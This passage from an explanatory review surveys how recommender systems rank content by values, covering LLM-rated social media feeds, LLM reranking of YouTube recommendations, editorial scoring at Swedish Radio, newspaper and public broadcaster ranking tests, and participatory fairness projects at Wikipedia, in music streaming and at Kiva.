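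Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the new order of posts with X's in 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move every slider. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.06, so any two posts were almost as likely to swap places as to keep their order. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but the result doesn't establish this, because a random order would also average about 0. The low correlation shows that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, and the recognition tests are better evidence that they changed it in the intended direction. Neither study asked people which feed they would rather use.

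People also used the sliders for purposes that the theory doesn't cover. Their settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). In separate think-aloud sessions with 13 people, one raised Achievement to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned its slider down because on Twitter "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it", so a platform would have been wrong to read that setting as indifference.

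### A larger library of values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer users 78 values. They began with 145 from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a study of Reddit communities and the list by Stray and colleagues. They kept the values a model could find in a single post, then merged those that tended to appear together.

This selection left out values that can't be scored post by post. "Compassion" passed the test, but diversity of content failed because it describes a whole feed, and control over the recommender failed because it describes the platform. Values like these need rules for whole lists or changes to the interface.

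| | Schwartz feeds | Alexandria |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 19 | 78 |
| Ratings | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Where people see the result | A research site resembling Twitter | Live on X, after five to ten seconds |
| Posts available | About 210 to 270 | About 70 at a time |
| Average error of the model, and of individuals | 0.95 and 1.07 | 0.45 and 0.61 |

The two pairs of errors aren't comparable because the scales differ. Kolluri and colleagues also checked only 12 of the values, with 30 posts for each.

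In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single source. A larger experiment with 257 people suggests why. The 44 who had the full library often gave less weight to general values than people who had only one source. For example, the average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 in the single-source group and 0.07 with the full library, perhaps because people could choose "Tolerance" or "Broadminded" instead. More choice can make preferences more precise, but few news readers will want to study 78 definitions.

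Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Schwartz's theory, which, unlike Alexandria, shows which values conflict. But both systems calculate scores with the same kind of sum, which ignores those conflicts. The theory influenced which values the researchers offered and led them to rate all 19 together, but users can still set both tradition and independent thought to the maximum. The researchers acknowledge that the separate sliders hid some conflicts. An interface could make better use of the theory by warning people when their choices conflict, or by showing which posts would move down when they raise a value.

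### Instructions in place of weights

A system can also skip the ratings and ask a language model to reorder the items directly. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this with three language models on YouTube recommendations. They used the viewing histories of 97 Americans and the 30 videos that YouTube suggested at each point.

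When the only instruction was to match the person's history, the recommendations became more relevant but politically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such material before. When instructed to increase variety and demote those videos, all three models showed far fewer of them near the top. The recommendations were then less relevant than under the first instruction, but still more relevant than YouTube's own ranking.

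In a check against human judgements, 38% of the videos that the researchers' classifier flagged as problematic were false alarms. This limits how precisely they could measure the improvement, and it would matter even more to a platform that used the classifier to demote people's videos.

Prompts can capture distinctions that are hard to put into a formula, such as the difference between reporting a conspiracy theory and promoting it. But a prompt for variety "while preserving relevance" doesn't specify how much relevance the platform will give up, so an outsider can't see the trade-off as they could with a weight. The same prompt wording also had different effects on different models. Ghasemian and colleagues call the design of a prompt a value-laden choice, and the choice of model is one too. A company that replaced its model would need to recheck its guardrails even if the prompt hadn't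 changed.

### A caring post and a caring feed

Rating what a post expresses doesn't predict how it will affect readers. One of the two hand-scored examples in the prompt by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues is a report from a war zone about a child killed while carrying a white flag. The researchers gave it 6 for Caring because it expresses deep concern for the victims. Someone who turned up Caring hoping for a gentler feed could find this post at the top. It may deserve attention, but the rating doesn't show whether it will make readers more caring or leave them angry or exhausted.

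A single topic can also serve several values. Stray and colleagues point out that a post about football may help friends arrange to watch a match together or only report the score. The rating method also doesn't account for who wrote a post, so a company's slogan about kindness could score as highly as a friend's offer of help. If a large platform ranked by such ratings, advertisers and influencers would soon learn to write more of these slogans.

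The ratings may also carry cultural bias. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that popular language models tend to reflect Western values, and that there are no objectively correct labels to test them against. All the participants in their two studies lived in the United States, as did the people who rated the posts for Epstein and colleagues, so agreement between the model and these raters can't reveal a bias they share.

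Adding up weighted ratings also fails to capture preferences that depend on context. A user might want posts about caring and public safety only when the subject is politics, but the sum counts these values wherever they appear. The sum also favours posts that express many values. If the weights are equal, a post with a 2 on each of three values scores as much as one with a 6 on a single value. A more complex formula could handle these cases, but users would find it harder to understand.

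Giving people what they ask for may narrow what they see. Kolluri and colleagues warn of a filter bubble based on values, in which people promote only the values that fit their ideology. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from the level typical of other users. This would make it hard to filter out an opposing value completely, but somebody would have to set the limit, and it would override some users' explicit choices.

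Finally, both systems could work only with posts that X had already selected, largely for engagement. In the feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values, and values with a personal focus were more than twice as strong as those with a social focus. If none of the available posts expresses humility, setting Humility to 1 has no effect. X could apply the same ratings when it first selects candidate posts, but a browser extension can't access that step.

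## News organisations that rank by editorial and public values

Unlike a browser extension, a news organisation produces or buys its own items, and its staff decide which of them the algorithm may choose from. The catalogue is also small enough for people to judge. Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), a Dutch financial newspaper, publishes about 70 articles a day, so its editors could rate every one of them, which no large social platform could do with its users' posts.

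Many news organisations have a written mission. The law requires public service media to put values such as universality, independence and diversity at the core of their work, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022). Commercial newspapers choose their own missions. Both employ people who decide every day which stories matter most and can explain why.

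### Swedish Radio's ratings

Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, feeds editors' judgements directly into its ranking. Its staff produce hundreds of short news clips a day, and an editor rates each one on three scales before it is published. Zachrison (2020), then in charge of digital news development there, described the scales in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*.

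| Rating | What the editor chooses or considers |
|---|---|
| Importance | Extraordinary, large, standard or light |
| Public service value | Whether the story covers a neglected area or community, includes the people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotion, tells a compelling story in sound, or grew out of dialogue with listeners |
| Lifespan | Short (a traffic jam), standard or long (an investigation) |

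The system turns the ratings into a score, which determines the clip's place in playlists and on news websites. The score starts falling as soon as the clip is published. In Zachrison's example, an important story with high public service value might start at 25 points and lead the list, but a new story with average ratings will overtake it a couple of hours later. Zachrison gives no formula, but a longer lifespan could slow the fall. To use invented numbers, if the first story loses 5 points an hour, it will be level with a new 15-point story after two hours. If it has a long lifespan and loses only 2 points an hour, it will stay ahead of new 15-point stories for five hours.

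Before Swedish Radio, the Stockholm newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used editors' ratings to help arrange its front page. In 2015 it tried out scores such as 3.5 for a 4% fall in the stock market and 4.0 for a prime minister's proposal for more security cameras, WAN-IFRA reports. It combined these scores with an estimate of how long each story would stay relevant. Swedish Radio added a separate rating for public service value, so a story of ordinary importance can rank higher because a reporter went somewhere the broadcaster rarely covers. This rating both measures public service value and is part of what the system optimises.

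The 26 local newsrooms began using the algorithm to order their websites and playlists in September 2020. Zachrison said in the Hamburg Media School interview *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* that each newsroom rates its own stories, partly to avoid a metropolitan bias, and that editors can easily change the order. At first, editors rated most items "standard", which was a problem because the order depends mainly on when each clip came out if nearly all of them have the same ratings.

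By 2024, Swedish Radio had analysed 32,600 clips. Those with both high news value and high public service value had 30–40% more listening, Zachrison told The Fix (*What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?*, 2024). This is weak evidence that listeners appreciate these qualities, because the algorithm puts highly rated clips where more people will hear them. A better test would randomly vary the weight the algorithm gives to public service value for some listeners.

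The effect on reporters is better documented. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnographic study of the system from 2018 to 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively to convey a sense of place. It argues that the main effects on the organisation came from the rating scheme more than from the sorting. The ratings also gave managers data they could use to audit journalists' work and intervene in it. *Managing Public Service*, an earlier study based on observations and interviews with managers, likewise found that the project served to generate data about what journalists did. Reporters who know that recording on location raises the score have a good reason to leave the office, but they may also be tempted to add street noise to stories that don't need it.

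Some form of rating is still spreading within Swedish Radio. In November 2026 a headline on its website announced that it was grading all genres, although a grade doesn't necessarily affect the order of anyone's playlist.

### An early test at a Dutch newspaper

Swedish Radio's ratings are the same for every listener, but Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, tried to build a newsroom's values into a personalised ranking at FD, where all three worked at the time. FD had taken part in a study of journalistic values by Mariella Bastian and Natali Helberger, and the three followed it up with interviews and meetings among FD's developers, data scientists and journalists. They examined whether the ranking could surprise readers, offer fresh news, make people's reading more diverse and find readers for more of the paper's articles.

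They first compared the existing recommender with the editors' five highlighted articles, using a month of data from 115 readers. The recommender mixed sections more than the editors did, but repeated authors more often. A single reader's recommendations covered only about 12% of the paper's articles, against 30% for the editors' selection. But because readers got different lists, the recommendations together covered 77%.

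Only one value, freshness, went into the ranking. Staff considered both freshness and surprise important and feasible, and the researchers chose freshness because it was easy to implement and unlikely to make the recommendations much worse. Diversity and coverage depend on the whole list or on other readers' lists, so calculating them would have slowed the page down.

The measure of freshness, which Lu and colleagues call dynamism, is the share of articles in a list that were not in its previous version. If two of five are new, dynamism is 0.4. To raise it, the researchers gave newer articles a bonus:

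new score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

freshness = 1 − 1/(1 + log(1 + hours from the start of the test to publication))

Because the formula measures time from the start of the test, a newer article's advantage shrinks as the test goes on. With natural logarithms, an article from hour 48 has a freshness of 0.80, and one from a day earlier has 0.76. By hour 216, being a day newer adds only 0.003. A permanent system would need to count back from the present.

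The live test ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019 with 1,108 long-standing readers who had agreed to take part. Each was randomly assigned the old ranking or the new one. Dynamism rose from 0.946 to 0.980, and diversity and surprise rose slightly too. The researchers also scored how near the top of a list the clicked articles were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. In the three parts of the site with recommendations, this score went from 0.547 to 0.534, from 0.537 to 0.557 and from 0.498 to 0.474. None of these changes was statistically significant.

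Lu and colleagues conclude that they steered readers towards fresher articles without losing accuracy. They didn't show that people read fresher articles, because they measured dynamism only in the lists that the system produced. The accuracy score doesn't count clicks, so it could have stayed the same even if readers had clicked half as often. With about a thousand readers, the test could also easily have missed a small loss of accuracy. The study is still one of the few cases in which a newsroom named its values, changed a ranking to promote one of them and tested the result on real readers.

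### A larger test in Norway

Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, report a 34-day test four years later at Aftenposten, Norway's leading newspaper. It involved about 58,000 subscribers. Aftenposten's editors decide which articles the algorithm may use, and they place the top four and three or four others themselves. The algorithm fills as much as 90% of the front page, partly using a news value that journalists give each article on publication.

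| Part of the score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recent clicks | 50% | 40% |
| News value and time of publication | 25% | 20% |
| Click rate on the front page | 25% | 20% |
| Match with the reader's past behaviour | – | 20% |

With the new ranking, people clicked on 60.1% of the articles they saw, up from 52.4%. Clicks per person rose by only 1.2%, so the increase came mainly from people scrolling past fewer articles. The system showed 245 different articles a day instead of 142, and both the articles people saw and those they clicked were spread slightly more evenly across the paper's sections. The share of clicks that went to the most popular articles fell from 87.6% to 84.0%.

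Aftenposten kept the new ranking. Holzleitner and colleagues point out that most earlier reports of such tests don't make clear whether the publisher did so. Diversity was measured but not added to the objective, and it probably rose because the old formula had favoured popular articles so strongly. Recent clicks still count for twice as much as the component that contains the journalists' judgement, and personalisation reduced that component's share.

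### Public value measures in Germany

The German public broadcaster ZDF has published more about its measures than most. In *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), its staff describe translating values into "public value metrics". *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023) lists four: how much of the catalogue the system recommends, how often it recommends niche programmes, how diverse the recommendations are, and how often they fall outside a viewer's known interests.

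In 2023, automatic recommendations accounted for half of the viewing that began on the start page of ZDF's streaming service. ZDF filled some of the most prominent positions using a contextual bandit, an algorithm that keeps trying out items to learn which ones suit which group of users, and showed 150 different items a day there. Grün also reported that forcing some variety into the recommendations improved ordinary business measures. ZDF explains its algorithms and metrics on a public website. According to Jakob (2025), ZDF has since redesigned the service and introduced new algorithms and programme data, so these figures describe an older system.

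ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, has published a fuller comparison, *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested three algorithms, an editors' list and random selection on 109,318 users of ARD's video service for two weeks. The best algorithm was the simplest, which recommends programmes with audiences similar to those of programmes the person has already watched.

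| | Best algorithm | Editors' list | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 3.87% | 1.20% | 0.95% |
| Average share of a video watched | 49.7% | 32.7% | 36.8% |
| Share of the catalogue recommended | 78.6% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Recommendations from the most popular 2% | 79.4% | 98.0% | 44.5% |
| Diversity | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The comparison puts the editors at a disadvantage because their list stayed the same for two weeks and each user saw a random part of it. No single list could cover much of the catalogue. Among the three algorithms, the winner had the widest coverage and the least bias towards popular programmes, but also the lowest diversity, by a small margin. None of the three optimised for these measures. ARD's team used the measures to compare finished algorithms. This is an easier way to let a value affect what people see than adding it to the objective, but it works only if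 one of the available algorithms already serves that value well.

The BBC, for all its research into what its audience values, doesn't seem to have published comparable results.

### What practitioners mean by diversity

ARD calculates diversity from the differences between programmes' descriptions. The Public Service Algorithm uses a language model to find stories for editors in European public newsrooms. In this tool, diversity means amplifying voices that people don't often hear, according to YepNews.

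*Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, by Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten, describes a team that had trouble defining the main value for its new recommender. The researchers applied value-sensitive design at NPO, the Dutch national public broadcaster, by attending meetings, interviewing people inside and outside the organisation and reading project documents. The value was "pluriformity", a term close to diversity, and staff spent much of their meetings discussing what it meant. The developers didn't know how to turn it into code and didn't think that was their job. Their colleagues struggled to define it for them, partly because they knew little about programming. Most of the viewers the researchers interviewed barely knew the word.

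Pluriformity had a small role in the existing algorithm, which combined five factors: novelty, click rate, personal match, the fraction of a programme that people watched, and public values. The last factor came from viewers' ratings of programmes on eight values, including pluriformity. If every factor and every value had counted equally, pluriformity would have made up one-fortieth of the score. Harbers and colleagues argue that value-sensitive design too often treats "the designer" as one person, when the people who choose a value and those who write the code may work in different teams.

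For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked them to pick a diverse set of five items from 15. Nearly everyone mentioned balancing topics or genres, but they also had other ideas about what would make the set diverse.

| Where the diversity lies | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
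| Between the items | A mix of entertainment and information |
| Within one item | A political programme with guests from most of the major parties |
| In relation to the user | Books in which readers recognise themselves, or something beyond their usual interests |
| In relation to society | Parties in proportion to their size in government, or more room for minorities |

The last two rows each contain opposite instructions. If a viewer mostly watches programmes about her own community, recommending more of them serves recognition but does not broaden her horizons. Staff at the broadcaster wanted recommendations to do both. One of them said colleagues also tended to confuse giving different people different recommendations with showing a topic from several perspectives.

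The news organisation's recommender had no rule for diversity, because staff dealt with diversity when they chose and wrote the stories. Some at the library were content for people to read only comics, while others wanted to push them towards more highbrow books. Representing social groups is also difficult, because an organisation would need sensitive data about authors and perhaps about readers.

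Vrijenhoek and colleagues think a standard definition is unlikely and want each organisation to work out its own. Eleven of the 12 interviewees were white and nine were men, so even a definition they all accepted might not satisfy the groups they hoped to represent.

### Editors' authority and the audience's choice

A listener or viewer could object that these systems replace the audience's values with editors' values. None of Swedish Radio's three ratings measures what listeners say they want, and NPO pursued a value that few of its viewers could have explained.

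Part of the reply is that people can't ask for news they don't yet know about, which Stray and colleagues give as a reason for recommending news at all. Somebody has to judge what is important before any reader can. Public broadcasters can add that they have a legal duty to serve everyone, including people whose clicks would never attract an advertiser, and that they answer to public bodies for how they do it. FD and Aftenposten have no such mandate. Their subscribers can cancel, but cancelling gives no say to other people the coverage affects.

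This accountability is real but broad. In June 2026 Sweden's broadcasting review board found that Swedish Radio (Sveriges Radio) had fulfilled its public service mission in 2025 (Mediemyndigheten, *Granskningsnämndens bedömning av public service-redovisningarna för 2025*, 2026). The broadcaster reports that 79% of the public think it has great value for society. In Germany, outsiders can comment when ZDF's supervisory council reviews its online services. *Stellungnahme ZDF Drei Stufen Test* (2026), a submission from the civil society group D64, asks for user profiles that work across public broadcasters while collecting little data. But a listener can't infer from a favourable verdict on a whole broadcaster whether its algorithm gives too much weight to reporting from the scene. The review board would need to examine the algorithm's weights to determine that.

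A mandate also leaves editors much discretion, because a duty to offer diversity doesn't settle whether viewers should see more of their own community or more of others. Editors may also not follow the mandate closely, in which case it becomes a reason to overrule them. de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Entertain You*, found that editors' recommendations on a large German public service favoured entertainment, while personalised ones favoured both education and entertainment. They suggest testing more algorithmic recommendations to reduce the bias towards entertainment.

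At the broadcaster in Vrijenhoek and colleagues' interviews, staff choose the values and the audience judges which programmes serve them. The broadcaster sends users a daily survey about programmes they have recently watched, with questions such as whether a programme included certain population groups or several perspectives. It combines the answers into a public value score and balances this against personal relevance when recommending programmes. Viewers can still ignore the recommendations. Because viewers can rate only what they have watched, the broadcaster learns least about the programmes that few people find.

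## Three projects that went from interviews towards an algorithm

The Dutch broadcaster can act on its viewers' answers because it owns the recommender. University researchers have to either find a community or company that will run what they design, or simulate the results. Three research projects, on Wikipedia, music streaming and microlending, began by asking people what they wanted, and each got a different distance towards a working system.

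| | Wikipedia | Music | Kiva microlending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave their views | 59 members of volunteer groups | 9 musicians | 30 students, 23 employees, then 9 employees in workshops |
| Main concern | Finding new members without automated invitations | More exposure for women | Fairness to borrowers, lenders and local partners |
| What the researchers built | Four recommendation algorithms | A re-ranking rule | A re-ranking algorithm and a list of indicators |
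| Where it ran | Live for six months | In simulation | Algorithm in simulation, indicators not yet in use |
| Who judged the result | Organisers who used it, and the researchers | The researchers | The researchers |

### New members for Wikipedia's volunteer groups

Many Wikipedia volunteers belong to WikiProjects, groups that improve the articles on one subject, such as medicine or military history. There were once about 2,157 of these groups, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and only 12% of those had more than ten active members. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that recommends newcomers for the groups' organisers to invite.

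The researchers adapted value-sensitive design to algorithms in five steps. Designers study the stakeholders, build prototypes that reflect their values, agree with the community on how to test them, run and revise the prototypes, and evaluate their acceptance, accuracy and effects. The third step mattered in this project because Wikipedia's editors have sometimes stopped experiments on their community. The researchers published their plan in advance and let interested organisers sign up.

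To learn what organisers wanted, the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. They took the interests of newcomers and of Wikipedia as a whole from earlier research, so newcomers and the wider community had less chance than organisers to raise something unexpected. The answers led to three design choices.

| What organisers wanted | What pointed the other way | Design choice |
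|---|---|---|
| Editors with some experience | Wikipedia needs to keep its beginners | Recommend both, but rank them separately so that beginners aren't crowded out |
| Editors interested in the subject | Newcomers who know current members also do well | Two algorithms based on interests and two on relationships |
| To send the invitations themselves | Nothing | No automatic invitations; show organisers each candidate's record and the reason for the recommendation |

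To settle the conflicts, the researchers first removed any option that some group strongly objected to. They favoured options that some people liked and nobody strongly opposed. Where preferences still differed, they built several versions. GroupLens' *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, a summary from the researchers' lab, calls this method "value dams and flows". The method needs no weights or votes, but somebody still has to judge which objections are strong. For example, organisers' lack of enthusiasm for beginners didn't count as a strong objection.

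The tool considered active editors with fewer than 1,000 edits who had never edited a project's page. It counted those with fewer than 100 edits as beginners and the rest as experienced newcomers. Four algorithms ranked them:

- **Rule-based:** counts the candidate's recent edits to articles in the project's field.
- **Category-based:** compares the subjects of the candidate's edits with the project's subjects, using Wikipedia's 12 top-level categories.
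- **Bonds-based:** counts the candidate's edits to the personal discussion pages of current members.
- **Co-edit:** compares the articles that the candidate and current members have edited.

The co-edit algorithm uses this formula:

similarity = articles both have edited ÷ (√candidate's articles × √member's articles)

If a candidate has edited 25 articles, a member has edited 100, and they have 10 in common, the similarity is 10 ÷ (√25 × √100) = 0.2. Dividing by the square roots keeps members who edit everything from looking similar to everybody.

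### What happened in the live trial

Over six months, 16 organisers from 18 projects used the tool. They received 385 recommendations in four batches and sent 100 invitations. After the first batch they complained that some candidates had been blocked or warned for vandalism, so the researchers added a filter. Organisers also found the reasons behind the category-based and bonds-based algorithms confusing, so the researchers withdrew both. The category-based algorithm later came back with a new explanation, but Zhu and colleagues don't mention bringing back the bonds-based one. An algorithm with research behind it can therefore be removed from a live system because its users can't see why it should work.

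| Algorithm | Average rating out of 5 | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit | 2.76 | 28% |
| Category-based | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | 2.33 | 22% |

Organisers rated the simplest algorithm clearly highest, though its average rating was only just above the middle of the scale. They had said beforehand that they preferred people with a record of editing on their subject. Their ratings measure what they accepted, not which algorithm found the people who would contribute most.

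Organisers invited 32% of beginners and 34% of experienced newcomers, so the separate rankings seem to have protected beginners' chances of being invited. But the invitations made no measurable difference to how much beginners edited. The researchers compared each person's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after. Among experienced newcomers, these edits fell by 19% with an invitation and 62% without one. Among beginners, they fell by about 81% with an invitation and 82% without one. A team that had measured only the invitation rate would have concluded that the system served both groups equally well. One invited beginner wrote back that they couldn't find the project's page, and the researchers suggest sending beginners to a help forum first.

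Even for experienced newcomers, the invitations may not have caused the difference, because organisers chose whom to invite and may have picked people who would have stayed anyway. Those whom organisers saw but didn't invite kept 33% of their activity, slightly less than the 38% among people nobody contacted. If organisers invited a quarter of the experienced newcomers they saw, the invited and uninvited together kept about 45%, which is close enough to 38% for the organisers' choices to explain much of the result. Standard invitations that the researchers sent to randomly selected newcomers had no detectable effect. Zhu and colleagues propose a better test, in which organisers name everyone they would invite and the researchers then vary who gets which message.

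The tool was at least real, and organisers changed it while it was running. This would probably count as involvement on Ekstrand and colleagues' spectrum of participation, since the researchers kept the final say over the algorithms. Later Wikipedia studies that adopted the method have concentrated on its early stages. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) interviewed people with a stake in the software that predicts the quality of edits. *We Need a Woman in Music* (2022), on how Wikipedia decides which articles matter most, describes itself as carrying out the method's first step.

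### Musicians ask for more women in the recommendations

In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) also began with the people a system recommends or leaves out. They interviewed nine musicians (seven men and two women) who had started their careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but agreed that platforms should promote women until there was a balance. One wanted half of all recommendations to be music by women. Another advised gradual change, because listeners might otherwise dislike the recommendations and leave.

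It is unclear how far the musicians raised the subject of gender themselves. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) report in *What is fair?*, a fuller account of the interviews, that everyone brought it up in answer to an open question that didn't mention gender. But one of the guiding questions, on whether platforms should reproduce or change what people listen to, includes gender as an example. Of the 752 passages that the researchers classified by topic, 23 concerned gender balance, and one of the nine musicians contributed none of these. New music and the interests of labels and platforms each accounted for 82. The agreement on gender may be genuine, but it doesn't show that gender was the musicians' most pressing concern. Dinnissen (2023) later confirmed some of the interviews' findings on fairness with a larger group of artists.

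The researchers then measured the problem in listening data from the music site Last.fm, using a common algorithm that learns from what similar listeners play. Women made up 25.4% of the recommended artists, almost exactly their share of what people had listened to, so the algorithm added no bias by that measure. But the first woman appeared on average in about eighth place, and the first man between first and second.

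Part of this gap arises because the data contain fewer women, so even in a random order the first woman would appear in about fourth place. The rest may come from differences between listeners, since the average share can be 25% even if some people's lists are full of women and others contain hardly any.

### The penalty rule and its simulated effects

The re-ranking rule moves every male artist down by a fixed number of places, λ. Suppose λ is 7 and a listener's ranking has women in sixth and eleventh place and men everywhere else. The man in first place now counts as eighth, so the woman in sixth place moves to first. The woman in eleventh place overtakes the men who were between fifth and tenth and enters the top ten.

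The researchers simulated 20 rounds of recommendations to study the long-term effects. In each round, every listener played all ten recommended artists, and the algorithm learned from those plays before making the next recommendations. With λ at 7, women's share rose to about 27%, almost 2 percentage points above their share of people's original listening. With λ at 20, it rose to over 31%, more than 6 points above the original share. As the rounds went on, the algorithm also began to recommend more women by itself, so the rule had fewer artists to move.

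Accuracy fell by 4.9% with λ at 7 and by 15.0% with λ at 20, on a measure that gives more credit for placing artists the listener likes near the top. Ferraro and colleagues consider 7 a good compromise because it brings the average positions of the first woman and the first man close together in the long run. But 27% is far from the half that some of the musicians wanted. Whether the rule achieves "balance" therefore depends on which measure the platform uses, and the researchers don't report asking the musicians which one they meant.

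The study was a simulation, so it couldn't test the musicians' worry that listeners would reject the change. The simulated listeners play everything and never complain or cancel, and their plays also train the algorithm to recommend more women. The rule also isn't very gradual for listeners, because with λ at 7, any woman already in the top seven moves ahead of every man on the first day. A platform could follow the musicians' advice more closely by starting with λ at 1 and raising it every few weeks.

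*It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) simulated different ways in which listeners choose from their recommendations, and found that the re-ranking strategy affected fairness over time more than the way listeners chose. This makes the earlier result less dependent on one unrealistic assumption, but the evidence still comes from simulation. *Break the Loop* itself calls a study of real listeners crucial.

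The rule also requires data on each artist's gender. The data covered solo artists listed as male or female in a public music database, so it left out bands and non-binary musicians. Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of data beyond two genders a massive obstacle.

### Lenders, borrowers and Kiva

Researchers have worked for longer with Kiva, an American non-profit through which people lend small sums to borrowers who have little access to banks. According to Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues, Kiva had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries by early 2026. Lenders choose loans on its website and can contribute as little as $25. Local organisations called lending partners help borrowers apply.

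In the terms used earlier, lenders are the consumers and borrowers are the providers. Kiva recommends loans in search results, on its web pages and in emails to lenders who have money to lend again. A loan that few people see may not get funded, so the ranking can affect whether a borrower can buy medicine or stock for a shop.

The first of the Kiva studies, *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, asked potential users what they would want to know about a fairness goal. Its 30 participants were American university students, half of them in computing or related fields. The researchers didn't recruit them as Kiva lenders, but presented Kiva to them as an example of a platform that might adopt such a goal.

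Most of the lenders wanted Kiva to explain its goal. Some preferred one general explanation, while others wanted a short reason beside each recommended loan. Many wanted to know why borrowers in a particular area received too little money and what good a loan there could do. Several worried about manipulation and wanted to choose between fair and personalised recommendations. If most lenders chose personalisation, however, neglected borrowers would still receive too little money. An explanation avoids that problem because it lets Kiva change the ranking openly.

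For *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023), Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees. According to Kaya and Bogers, the interviews covered fairness in loan recommendations and how Kiva prioritises lenders, borrowers and lending partners, but none of those groups took part directly. Employees tended to understand fairness in terms of the people they worked with most closely, so a single fairness formula would have favoured one department's view.

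### An algorithm for several kinds of fairness

In *Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (2022), Burke, Mattei and colleagues presented SCRUF-D, a re-ranking algorithm that can handle several definitions of fairness at once. It represents each fairness concern with a software agent. One agent might handle fairness for loans from a neglected region, and another for loans to women.

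Each time a lender needs recommendations, the algorithm first decides which agents take part. This can depend on how badly recent recommendations have served each agent's concern, and on whether the lender seems open to loans that address that concern. The algorithm then combines those agents' preferences with the ordinary personalised ranking, for example by using a voting rule or adding up scores.

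Suppose the personalised scores for three loans are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the third loan comes from a region that has recently had too little exposure. If that region's agent adds 0.25, the third loan rises to 0.95 and leads the list. Once the region has had enough exposure, the agent stops adding to the score and the loan returns to third place. The music rule, by contrast, moves men down by the same number of places no matter how well women are doing.

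This flexibility makes SCRUF-D a good match for an organisation whose staff disagree about fairness. But each agent needs a measure of how well the system serves its concern and a way to tell which loans would help. Kiva also has to decide which concerns get an agent and how much influence each agent has. The algorithm's developers have shown in simulations that it can balance several concerns over time, but the simulations don't show whether real lenders would fund the loans it moves up.

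### The 2026 workshops and three kinds of justice

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues went back to Kiva's staff to find out what such measures should cover. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they held three online workshops with nine employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. The first dealt with search results for a new lender, about whom Kiva knows little, and the second with personalised emails to existing lenders. In both, participants listed the factors that matter for fairness, picked the three most important and discussed how favouring each one would affect everybody else.

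The researchers analysed the discussions and found that the concerns fitted organisational justice, a three-part theory from the study of workplaces.

**Interactional justice** concerns how people are treated and represented. On Kiva, this largely means how the site presents borrowers. One employee called photographs "the humanizing elements" of a borrower's story. Another pointed out that a large, clear picture of a smiling face would probably attract more lenders, which is unfair to borrowers without one. Kiva advises borrowers on how to present themselves, according to *Smiles in Profiles* (2022), but not every borrower has a good camera. Staff also wanted lenders to understand a borrower's circumstances, but many lenders never opened the full version of the detailed borrower page after Kiva made it collapsible.

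**Procedural justice** concerns how decisions are made. Staff disagreed about how much Kiva should choose for its lenders, which one staff member called "playing God". One suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as farmers' markets do with stalls. Another wanted lenders to decide on arrival whether to search for themselves or let Kiva choose. Staff also disagreed about personalisation. It could trap lenders in an echo chamber, but lenders who see loans they like may return and fund more borrowers.

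**Distributive justice** concerns who gets what. Employees found this hard to judge. One asked whether fairness could be measured by checking if loans posted on the same day had attracted money equally fast. Another thought that treating every loan the same might be unfair because loans differ.

An invented example shows why the second objection matters. Suppose Kiva's lenders fully fund 90% of the loans from region A and 60% of those from region B. The gap could come entirely from loan size rather than bias against B. This would happen if lenders funded all small loans and half of the large ones in both regions, and small loans made up 80% of A's loans and 20% of B's (80% + 10% = 90% and 20% + 40% = 60%). Explaining the gap doesn't settle whether it is fair. If people in B need large loans because equipment costs more there, Kiva might want to give those loans more exposure.

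### Which indicators could Kiva compute?

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues propose nine indicators but don't say which Kiva could compute from its existing data. The last column therefore gives a likely answer, based on what the website shows or would normally record.

| Kind of justice | Proposed indicator | Could existing data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Borrower characteristics, such as age and gender | Gender yes, since lenders can filter by it; age if Kiva records it |
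| Interactional | Photo characteristics, such as the emotion conveyed | Partly: Kiva has the photos, but people or software must label them |
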